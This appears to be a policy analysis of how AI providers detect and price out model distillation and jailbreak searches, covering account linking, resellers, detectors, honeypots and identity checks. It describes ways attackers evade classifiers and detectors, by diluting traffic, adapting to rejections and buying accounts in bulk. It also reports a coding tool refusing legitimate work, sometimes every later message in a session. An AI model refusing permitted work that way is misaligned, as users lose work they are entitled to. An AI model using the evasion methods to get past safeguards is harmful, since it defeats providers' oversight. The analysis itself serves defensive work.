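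Automated linking also makes mistakes. In November 2026, Google disabled a developer's account, saying it appeared to have been created or used alongside multiple other accounts to break the rules. The developer said a long period of inactivity, followed by a trial subscription, had triggered the fraud detection (Faisal, 2026, *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake*). Google restored the account within a day and said the suspension was unrelated to AI use. But the developer's complaint had reached millions of people, including an employee of Google DeepMind. Most people in this position have only an appeal form (Sharma, 2026, *A Google account ban just went viral*).

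### Resellers and borrowed customers

Resellers make it harder to define a single attacker. Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool of accounts after Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so they apparently belonged to a proxy service with several clients. A provider that links every account in such a network has found the reseller but may still not know which client sent which query.

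Ordinary questions from the students, programmers and hobbyists in the gray market that Uren describes also make an account look less like part of a distillation campaign. Anthropic forbids resale and doesn't offer Claude in China, so it can ban the whole network without separating the distillers from the hobbyists. A company that allows resale would have to work out which of the reseller's customers were distilling its model.

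Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes how attackers automate the supply of accounts. Publicly available software registers accounts in bulk, handles the verification steps and pools accounts from several AI companies behind one interface. Other tools make each account appear to come from a different device. The groups Google observed were mainly interested in hacking rather than distillation, so the same supply serves several kinds of attacker. Google recommends looking for the account-pooling services' network infrastructure, which may be harder to replace than the accounts.

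Some companies have collected data without writing their own prompts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek forwarded selected requests from users of coding tools to Claude, and Xiaomi replayed its users' conversations through it. SenseTime bought transcripts that other services had recorded. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that sells access only to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and doesn't disclose its connection to MiniMax.

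Prompt similarity is a weak signal against these methods, but a provider may still notice instructions that the distiller adds or traffic that passes through a known proxy. If the distiller buys finished transcripts, the provider's best chance is to find the reseller.

Banning accounts can also hurt people who had nothing to do with the campaign. Anthropic says proxy services use API keys stolen from legitimate companies. A provider has to block a stolen key, but the owner then loses access until they replace it. For other suspicious accounts, Anthropic can require proof of identity and ban those that don't provide it. In February it also tightened checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, the routes that operators most often used to set up fraudulent accounts.

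### What providers share

Anthropic shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. Its September report gives examples of similar indicators from a different kind of case, a network of dating apps that used Claude to run fake profiles. The report lists the operation's domain names, app names and a server address. Another company can search its logs for details like these without reading its customers' conversations or receiving anyone else's.

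One provider can also see evidence of an attack on another. Anthropic could see part of a Zhipu campaign that mainly targeted a rival American company's best model. Zhipu had that model solve cybersecurity challenges and used Claude mainly to grade the answers. It had first tried to use Claude Fable, but switched to an older Claude model and the rival's because its employees thought those models had weaker safeguards.

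The NSA, CISA and FBI want model providers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare activity for this reason. The need became more obvious in December, when people with direct knowledge of the matter told The Information that many Chinese developers were turning to Gemini after Anthropic and OpenAI had cracked down (*Google's Gemini Becomes Hottest Distillation Target in China After Rivals Crack Down*). Google DeepMind is banning suspicious accounts and preparing further measures, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026).

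If the operators kept the same proxies and payment methods when they moved to Gemini, Google could use the other companies' indicators to find them early. If they bought new accounts from another reseller, those indicators would be less useful. Either way, the move is evidence that a provider can make its own model less attractive to distillers without reducing distillation overall.

### Earlier attempts to detect suspicious queries

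A similar problem arises with image classifiers. An adversarial image contains small changes that make a classifier give the wrong answer. An attacker who can't see inside the classifier may have to send thousands of slightly different versions to find one. In 2019, Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed stateful detection, in which the provider stores each account's queries and bans the account when new queries are too similar to earlier ones. Blacklight, published in 2022, compared compact fingerprints of images across all accounts, so opening new accounts didn't help the attacker.

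These defenses worked against existing attacks but not against attackers who adapted to them. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023) showed that attackers could use the system's rejections to learn how different their images had to be. Adapting their attacks this way raised success rates against several of the defenses from almost zero to almost 100%.

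Detectors for model extraction include PRADA (2019) and SEAT (2021). PRADA analyzes the distances between an account's queries, while SEAT detects pairs of unusually similar queries. Neither transfers well to language models. Liu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, tested both on text with their original scoring. PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, which is slightly worse than guessing. SEAT flagged 14.3% of honest users and 15.0% of attackers.

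### Testing a whole window of traffic

Liu and colleagues' own detector looks for a change in the mixture of queries. It works as follows:

1. The provider converts each query into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. It compares many pairs of batches from past traffic that it believes to be harmless, and sets a threshold that 95% of the resulting scores stay below.
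3. It collects a window of 1,500 new queries, compares them with 20 harmless batches and averages the scores.
4. If the average is above the threshold, it raises an alarm.

The score is a standard statistical measure called the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

D = S(new, new) + S(normal, normal) − 2 × S(new, normal),

where S is the average similarity between pairs of queries from the two batches named. If the new queries resemble normal ones as much as normal ones resemble each other, the terms cancel and D is close to zero. For example, suppose two normal queries have an average similarity of 0.30, two attack queries 0.50, and an attack query and a normal one 0.20. A window that contains only attack queries then has D = 0.50 + 0.30 − 0.40, or 0.40.

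If attack queries make up a share ρ of the window, they shift the mixture ρ times as much as they would if they filled the window. D measures the square of this shift, so it falls to ρ² × 0.40. D is 0.004 at a share of 10% and 0.001 at 5%. An attacker who halves the share by adding ordinary traffic therefore cuts the signal to a quarter.

The researchers tested fourteen pairs of attack and normal query sets. The attack queries included medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts and text derived from Wikipedia. The normal queries came from public collections of chatbot conversations, news articles, film reviews and similar text.

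| Share of attack queries in the window | Windows flagged |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| 5% | 59.0% |
| 10% | 93.7% |
| 25% or more | 100% |

The most sensitive of the alternatives adapted to the same test caught 70.5% of windows with a 5% share, but it also flagged 14.2% of harmless windows. A provider that tests 10,000 harmless windows a day would get 1,420 false alarms instead of about 30.

The detector works much better on large windows. On five of the pairs, it caught 93.6% of windows with a 10% share when they contained 1,500 queries, but only 4.8% when they contained 100. An account that sends 26 queries a day would take nearly two months to fill the larger window, so the provider has to combine traffic from several accounts. It can't combine everything, because that would dilute the distiller's share. If a service handled 100 million queries a day, 640,000 from one distiller would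 be only 0.64% of the total. Random variation in D shrinks roughly in proportion to the window size, while the signal shrinks with the square of the share, ρ². Detecting a share of 0.5% as reliably as one of 5% would therefore take a window about 100 times as large, or 150,000 queries instead of 1,500.

A provider would probably first group accounts by payment method, network or reseller, then test each group. A distiller that makes up 0.64% of all traffic might make up half the traffic of one proxy network. An alarm applies to the whole window, so the provider still has to find out which accounts caused it.

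Liu and colleagues tested two attacks that chose more normal-looking queries. On film reviews, detection at a 5% share fell from 84% to 70% for one attack and 78% for the other. Both were still caught every time at shares of 10% or more, and the copied models' accuracy fell from 76% to 67%. The attackers therefore lost a lot of accuracy for a modest drop in detection, though others may find a better trade-off.

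The detector depends heavily on a clean sample of normal traffic. When unnoticed attack queries made up 1% of that sample, the detection rate for windows containing 5% attack queries fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. When they made up 5% of the sample, the detector flagged 62.7% of harmless windows and only 0.3% of windows containing 5% attack queries, because that mixture now looked normal. A provider whose past traffic already includes unnoticed distillers could easily have this problem.

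The experiments are also easier than real monitoring because the attack and normal queries mostly come from different collections, so the detector may partly recognise differences in subject or style. The test includes nothing like Moonshot's forwarded requests, which came from people using a chatbot normally. It also leaves out multi-turn conversations and queries from software agents, which were among the main targets in the reported campaigns. However, a real provider can use payment, timing and account data that this detector ignores.

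### Honeypots that waste an attacker's queries

In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) propose leaving a suspected attacker's account open and wasting its queries. They built a honeypot of 1,500 linked topics for each of medicine, finance and law. The topics, such as obsolete ways of classifying diseases, are real but almost useless for the tasks an attacker wants to copy. When a session looks suspicious, the system adds a sentence about one of these topics to each answer. A program that takes its next questions from the previous answers will ask about the topic, receive an answer that mentions three more, and continue in the same way.

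The tests used GPT-4.1 as the teacher and Llama 3.1 8B as the student, with 500 queries. On medical exam questions, the student agreed with the teacher 62.3% of the time without the honeypot and 54.1% with it. Average agreement over five tests in the three subjects fell from 44.0% to 37.8%. The attacker lost about three quarters of its medical queries to honeypot topics, but the student's agreement with the teacher fell by only about eight percentage points.

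How well the honeypot works depends on how the attacker chooses questions. Two attackers chose the questions from a fixed list that their student model was least sure about, and agreement fell by 4.4 points for one and 8.3 for the other. It fell by 3.8 points when the attacker chose questions at random, but by only 0.9 when the attacker imitated ordinary users' questions and ignored earlier answers. The effect also shrank when the original attacker split the 500 queries into 20 sessions of 25, from about eight points to 1.1, which is less than the variation between repeated runs. The Alibaba accounts averaged 26 queries a day in the spring, so a detector that starts again with every session would be badly suited to a campaign like that.

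Dai and Dong report that none of 8,242 harmless queries triggered the honeypot, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds. Their suspicion score gives a query at most 0.50 for its length and wording, and adds more as the session gets longer. The honeypot triggers at 0.60, so a query scored at the start of a session can't trigger it, whatever the query contains. Dai and Dong also simulated 500 harmless sessions of 50 queries each and had no false triggers, but by their own calculation the score in such a session can't exceed 0.57.

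The published formula doesn't fit the reported detection times either. With a budget of 500 queries, a session couldn't reach 0.60 before about its 72nd query, yet the paper reports detection at the fifth. The formula also uses the attacker's total budget, which a real provider wouldn't know.

The honeypot still has an advantage over altering answers. Its content is all true, so an honest customer flagged by mistake gets the usual answer plus an irrelevant sentence. Dai and Dong suggest adding up suspicion over an account's sessions, or over several sessions with the same API key. If a distiller uses thousands of accounts, the provider would first have to link them.

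### What bans achieve against a jailbreak search

A jailbreak searcher needs only one good answer, so a ban has to come before the first success. Suppose that each attempt has a probability p of succeeding unnoticed and a probability d of being flagged, and that one flag ends the account. Otherwise, with probability 1 − p − d, the attacker tries again. The account can succeed on the first attempt, on the second after one uneventful attempt, and so on:

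p + (1 − p − d) × p + (1 − p − d)² × p + … = p / (p + d).

The attacker therefore needs an average of (p + d)/p accounts per success, which is the same as 1 + d/p. The average account yield is 1/(p + d) queries. For p = 0.001, this gives:

| Chance of a flag per attempt (d) | Average queries per account | Average accounts per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 501 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 101 |
| 0.01 | 91 | 11 |
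| 0.001 | 500 | 2 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives about 1,000 queries in every row, because the attacker needs an average of 1/p attempts whatever the provider does about the accounts. Bans force the attacker to spread those attempts over more accounts, which makes them a strong defense if accounts are expensive but a weak one if the attacker can buy them in bulk.

A cap on each account helps most when detection is poor. With d = 0.01, a cap of 50 attempts per account raises the average number of accounts an attacker needs from 11 to about 26. With d = 0.5, the cap makes almost no difference, because most accounts are detected within a few attempts.

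Providers may be reluctant to ban someone after a single flag. If they wait for three, an account fails the attacker only when it draws three flags before its first success, which happens with probability (d/(p + d))³. For p = 0.001 and d = 0.5, the attacker then needs about 167 accounts instead of 501. But honest customers are much less likely to be banned. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless query in 1,000, a customer who sends 1,000 queries has a 63% chance of at least one flag but an 8% chance of three or more.

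The formula assumes that p and d stay constant and that the provider flags the attacker before returning a harmful answer. If the provider reviews queries an hour later, the attacker loses the account but keeps the answer. An attacker running a guided search can also carry progress over to a new account, so p rises as the attacker uses up accounts. Banning accounts separately doesn't undo that progress, but a provider that links them can recognise the search when it continues on another account and study the attempts to improve its filters.

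*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs*, by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, describes an automated attack that defeated safety classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. The attack is hard to stop by looking at requests one at a time, but it triggers many flags while it searches, so the paper recommends monitoring batches of requests as well. If the provider only blocks each flagged request, the attacker can learn from the block and continue. Counting flags against the account and any linked accounts makes the search much easier to interrupt.

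Distillers sometimes run such searches too. Anthropic reports that one laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Claude's safeguards stopped the vast majority, but the laboratory then used the few successful techniques in a larger campaign. The failed requests gave Anthropic thousands of chances to notice the test before the campaign began.

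Bans are much less effective once an attacker has a reliable jailbreak. For example, with p = 0.7 and d = 0.1, an account has an 87.5% chance of succeeding before it is flagged. An attacker who developed the jailbreak on an open model, or got it from someone else, may never send the provider the long series of failed queries that would have revealed the search.

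## What limits and prices cost attackers and ordinary users

Caps and bans deter an attacker only if replacing the lost accounts costs enough to matter. The total cost of an attack is roughly

cost = N × c + (N/m) × a.

N is the number of queries the attack needs, c is the price of one query, m is the account yield, which depends mainly on how soon the provider bans each account, and a is the price of a working account. The attacker pays N × c for the queries and buys N/m accounts. Dividing the total by N × c gives

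1 + a / (m × c),

the factor by which limits and bans multiply the cost of the queries alone.

Suppose a working account costs $5 and a jailbreak search needs 1,000 queries at 1 cent each, or $10 in total. If the attacker can make only 50 queries from each account, the search also requires 20 accounts, which cost $100. The total rises from $10 to $110, which is still cheap.

A distiller who wants 10 million answers at 2 cents each pays $200,000 for the queries. If each account yields 1,000 answers, the distiller also needs 10,000 accounts, which cost $50,000 at $5 each and bring the total to $250,000. If the provider cuts the yield to 50 answers per account, the distiller needs 200,000 accounts and pays $1.2 million in total.

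An honest customer usually needs only one account, so making accounts harder to get, or banning attackers sooner, burdens attackers far more than most customers. Raising the price of a query doesn't have this advantage, because a business that processes 10 million documents pays as much extra as a distiller who collects 10 million answers.

### The same attacks at 2026 prices

Providers charge separately for input tokens (the prompt) and output tokens (the answer). In October 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost $5 and $30 in June, according to Gizmodo's *How Much Does It Really Cost to Use Claude Fable*. The table gives the price of a 500-token prompt with two answer lengths. The longer answer, 5,000 tokens, is about the average length of the examples DeepSeek used to distill R1.

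| Model | 500-token answer | 5,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 3.0 cents | 25.5 cents |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.8 cents | 15.3 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2 cents | 10.2 cents |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.6 cents | 5.1 cents |

The assumed price of 1 cent per jailbreak query is about right for Opus 5.5, but the assumed 2 cents per long reasoning trace is too low. Ten million long answers from Opus 5.5 would cost a distiller $1.02 million, not including the cost of accounts.

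The campaigns that Anthropic reported in February averaged about 667 queries per account. At that rate, collecting 10 million answers takes about 15,000 accounts. At $5 each, the accounts cost $75,000, which adds only 7% to the distiller's bill. To double the bill, the provider would have to reduce the average to about 49 queries per account.

Distillers can also get batch discounts meant for ordinary businesses. Anthropic charges half price for batches, which are groups of requests that it processes later instead of immediately. That would reduce the cost of the 10 million answers to about $510,000. A guided jailbreak search can't make much use of batches, because each new prompt depends on the previous answer.

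### Subscriptions, free credit and resale

Many attackers pay much less than the list price. A flat-rate subscription costs the same however much of its allowance the customer uses, so in the formula c is zero and a is the monthly fee. On a $200 plan, each query costs $200/m. If an account yields 2,000 long answers before the provider caps or bans it, each answer costs 10 cents, about the list price for Opus 5.5, and if it yields 20,000, each costs 1 cent.

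Early bans are more effective against subscriptions than against accounts that pay per token, because the attacker also loses the unused part of the allowance. At 667 answers per account, each answer from a $200 plan would cost 30 cents, three times the list price. But the February average covers several kinds of account, and subscriptions alone may have yielded more.

Resellers profit from the same difference in price. Qian's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes dividing a $200 Claude Max plan among several customers, each with an hourly token quota. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻) reports in *倒卖Token，隐秘的中转站生意有多暴利* that some resellers divide each plan among 20 people and that profit margins can exceed 50%. Other resellers pay almost nothing for their supply, including employees of large technology companies who secretly resell their employer's cheap or unlimited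 access.

Free credit can make a new account worth more than it costs. Qian reports that resellers register accounts in bulk to collect Anthropic's $5 of free API credit. The credit buys about 415 short answers from Opus 5.5, or 49 long ones. Someone who can register an account for $1 gets $5 worth of queries, then abandons the account and opens another, so they lose nothing if the first is banned after its credit runs out.

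*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) adds two kinds of payment fraud. Some customers use the service and then have their bank reverse the payment, and others pay with stolen cards.

These methods let some resellers offer discounts larger than the 70 to 90% that Uren reports. The ten cheapest services that Lenhard tracked had median discounts of 94% to 98%. One package offered $3,333 of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan, or about $60, which is less than 2 cents per dollar. Lenhard gives the rate as 13 cents per dollar, apparently because he treated yuan as dollars. At a 90% discount, 10 million long answers from Opus 5.5 would cost about $102,000 instead of $1.02 million.

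A distiller who buys from a reseller doesn't pay separately for accounts. The reseller replaces banned accounts and includes the expense in its prices, so resale prices roughly limit what an account can cost. At a 90% discount, an account that yields 667 long answers brings in about $6.80, and a reseller who pays more than that for it loses money unless it has another source of income. Several Chinese developers told Qian that resellers make their real profit by selling records of customers' conversations, although nobody has verified how common this is.

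Sellers of very cheap access may supply a different model from the one they advertise. Qian cites an audit of 17 proxy services by researchers at CISPA, a German security institute. One service sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, while Google's own API scored 84%. A distiller has to check for such substitutions, and if half the answers come from a weaker model, each genuine answer costs twice as much. Ordinary students and programmers who buy the same access are less able to detect the fraud.

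### What identity checks add to the price of an account

Anthropic began asking some users for proof of identity in April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, these users need a physical government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* describes a similar check.

An attacker can pay other people to pass these checks. The closest published comparison is the black market around Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that identified people by scanning their eyes. Qian reports that iris scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya sold for less than $30. The table shows what would happen if a verified Claude account cost $30 instead of $5. All queries are priced at the list rate for Opus 5.5.

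| Attack | Queries alone | With $5 accounts | With $30 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak search: 1,000 queries, 50 per account | $12 | $112 | $612 |
| Distillation: 10 million queries, 667 per account | $1.02 million | $1.09 million | $1.47 million |
| Distillation: 10 million queries, 50 per account | $1.02 million | $2.02 million | $7.02 million |

Identity checks and early bans together cost the distiller much more than either does alone. The last total may be too low, because it assumes that the attacker can find 200,000 people willing to pass an identity check for $30 each. The price would probably rise long before the attacker found that many.

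Attackers can respond by buying a few expensive accounts with large allowances. As US companies tightened their controls, some resellers turned to shell companies, according to IANS's *Underground market for Anthropic's Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* (2026). The shell companies, some based in the United States and others in Southeast Asia or the Middle East, sign business contracts with Anthropic or with Amazon's cloud service. If such a company cost $10,000 to set up but yielded a million long answers before Anthropic discovered it, it would add 1 cent to the price of each. A $5 account that yields 50 answers adds 10 cents. Because an account adds a/m to the price of each answer, a strict check on new accounts achieves little if the accounts that pass it can send almost unlimited traffic.

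A jailbreak attacker who needs only 20 queries can use a single account, so its price hardly matters. The loss of anonymity may matter more. Menon and Cheng note that each query risks detection, and an attacker who verified the account with their own passport has to consider the consequences, such as being reported to the police. The formula leaves out this risk, which is much smaller for a foreign company that works through intermediaries. Just Security describes the expected cost of distillation to those responsible as "near-zero".

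### What the attacker stands to gain

DeepSeek reported a training cost of $5.6 million for its V3 model. The NSA, CISA and FBI call this figure misleading because it excludes the cost of data they say DeepSeek obtained through distillation. At list price, 10 million long answers from Opus 5.5 would cost less than a fifth of the $5.6 million. The leading American laboratories invest billions of dollars in computing for training, according to Just Security.

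Suppose reaching a certain level of ability costs a company $100 million without a teacher, and distillation cuts this to a third, saving $67 million. For the 10 million answers to cost that much, a provider would have to limit $5 accounts to less than one query each, or $30 accounts to four or five. No commercial service could operate with limits that low. Bans could still stop the company if it couldn't get enough accounts, or if it lost them so often that it couldn't plan its training.

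The savings are smaller if the distiller has another teacher. If an openly downloadable model would produce a student almost as good, the extra benefit from Claude might be worth only $1 million, and the company could give up if the cost of access doubled. Limits therefore protect a provider best when its lead is small and it has the least to lose from being copied.

One harmful answer is harder to put a price on. A criminal who expects to steal $10,000 with it would pay $612 for the search, while a curious teenager might give up when asked for an ID. The $612 is also the cost of a search that needs 1,000 queries. A guided search that succeeds within an ordinary allowance, or a jailbreak already tested on an open model, would cost $30 or less. For the most dangerous requests, such as help with a biological weapon, the harm to the public could be far greater than anything the attacker would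 pay, so the provider can't rely on price.

### False alarms and charges for blocked requests

Limits and filters also stop legitimate work. At the 0.1% false-positive rate that Anthropic gives as an upper limit, 1,000 of every million legitimate requests would be blocked, most of them from heavy users. A programmer whose coding agent sends 500 requests a day would have one blocked every two days on average.

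People who work on sensitive subjects get far more false alarms than others. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, harmless cybersecurity and machine learning work can trigger the company's classifiers, as can beneficial research in the life sciences. If 0.1% of all legitimate requests were wrongly blocked, and all of those were among the 1% on sensitive subjects, one in ten legitimate requests on those subjects would be blocked.

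Users have reported some of these mistakes in Anthropic's coding tool, and yurukusa (2026) collects their reports in *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?*, a guide on a personal website. The blocked tasks included installing software on electronic devices, running routine administrator checks and making the user's own software more secure. Sometimes one block led the tool to refuse every later message in the session.

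On September 24, Anthropic resumed charging for requests blocked by its more accurate safeguards, 许 reports. These safeguards cover biology, the development of competing AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic says it measures few false positives in these categories and wants to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests blocked before the answer begins. Blocked requests in every category still count towards the customer's rate limit. If a classifier stops an answer partway, the customer pays for the part already written, which Anthropic instructs customers to discard.

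Wrongful blocks cost most honest customers little money, and the lost time probably matters much more. If each blocked request contains 20,000 input tokens, 1,000 wrongful blocks on Opus 5.5 cost $80.

The charge also does little to stop a jailbreak search. A blocked 500-token prompt on Opus 5.5 costs 0.2 cents, so 1,000 of them cost $2, and an attacker searching for cybersecurity jailbreaks pays nothing for attempts blocked in advance. Blocked prompts cost less than answered ones, so nearly all of the attacker's expense comes from replacing accounts.

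A distiller who extracts reasoning could pay much more because of the charge. Suppose extraction succeeds once in 500 attempts, as it did in OpenAI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, and each failed attempt uses 5,000 input tokens at the Opus 5.5 price. The failures would add about $10 to the cost of each trace, or $10 million for a million traces. A customer who triggers the same classifier by mistake would pay 2 cents for a request of the same length.

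In a post headed *Issue* on Google's developer forum, a user complains that customers now pay when Gemini refuses an unsafe prompt. According to the post, Gemini 3 Pro blocked such prompts without charge, but Gemini 3.1 Pro writes a refusal, and the customer pays for all the tokens, including those used to reason about the request.

### Heavy users and safety researchers

Some legitimate customers also show the signs of distillation that the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend watching for. A programmer who leaves several agents running overnight on a flat-rate plan uses far more than one would expect from the subscription price. A company that moves a finished product from one provider to another may reach its maximum usage on the first day.

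Even an accurate monitor would flag many honest customers, because they far outnumber distillers. Suppose a service has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to distillers, and its monitor flags 90% of the distillers and 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. If the provider banned all of them, more than nine in ten bans would be mistakes. It could instead ask flagged customers to verify their identity, which would take most of the honest ones a few minutes and let them keep their accounts.

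Limits and prices also hinder safety researchers, because their tests are attacks. To find out whether a defense lowers the whole curve of jailbreak success or changes its slope, they might need 8 million queries for each attack. With 500-token prompts and answers, this would cost about $96,000 on Opus 5.5, or half that in batches. Filters that block attempts before the model answers would reduce the bill, but the blocked attempts would still count toward the researchers' rate limits. Anthropic says discounts may be available for academic research.

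Bans may be a bigger obstacle than money for researchers. If the provider closes an account after 50 suspicious queries, an attacker can pay $5 to open another, but a researcher working under their own name can't legitimately open another 160,000. Strict limits therefore stop honest testing sooner than they stop the attacks being tested, unless the provider exempts researchers. Distillers could exploit such an exemption, as they have already used security research programs to gain access.

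Some defenses also require developers to adapt their software. Anthropic now applies its rule against editing a conversation's history to all accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2, including older accounts that are exempt on earlier models. This prevents distillers from avoiding the rule on these two models by buying an old account, but it also makes extra work for established customers. They benefit in one way, because a consistent history lets the API reuse more of a prompt it has already processed, which makes requests faster and cheaper.

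### Privacy and the cost of checking everyone

Anthropic says verification typically takes less than five minutes. If a provider required it from 10 million customers, they would spend up to 830,000 hours on it, worth nearly $17 million at $20 an hour. If verification raised the price of an account from $5 to $30, it would add about $375,000 to the cost of a distillation campaign with 15,000 accounts. This difference is a strong argument for verifying only customers whose accounts are suspicious or who want unusually high limits.

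Some people can't pass identity checks. Anthropic doesn't accept digital driver's licenses, photocopies, student cards or temporary paper IDs. OpenAI says it makes no exceptions when it asks a customer for identification.

Customers who do have the right document must trust a contractor called Persona, which collects and holds the ID and selfie. Anthropic decides how long the data is kept and how it is used, and the contract allows fraud prevention partners to use it only for verification and preventing fraud. This limits deliberate misuse, but a breach could still expose the data. The check also ends anonymous use, which could discourage someone from asking about an illness or an abusive employer.

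Identity checks can hurt people who have never used the model. Qian warns that criminals could reuse faces collected for verification to open bank accounts or create fake videos. The people in the pictures, many of them poor, would then face the legal consequences. Stricter checks may raise both the demand for their identities and the price.

### The commercial pressure to raise limits

Providers earn more when customers use more tokens. Anthropic invites customers who need more than its highest standard limits to contact its sales team, and it may offer discounts for large volumes. If a false alarm stops one of these valuable customers' products from working, the customer can move to a rival.

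Distillers who pay the list price are profitable customers too. At Opus 5.5 prices, Anthropic would lose $4 million in revenue for every trillion input tokens of their traffic it turned away, and $20 million for every trillion output tokens, before any discounts.

The provider's incentive is different for flat-rate plans. Twenty people who share one subscription may use far more computing than the fee covers, and a customer who reverses the payment brings in nothing. A provider has a commercial reason to stop both, even if it doesn't care about distillation. It has the least commercial reason to act against a distiller with an enterprise contract who pays every bill, and that customer may also have the highest limits.
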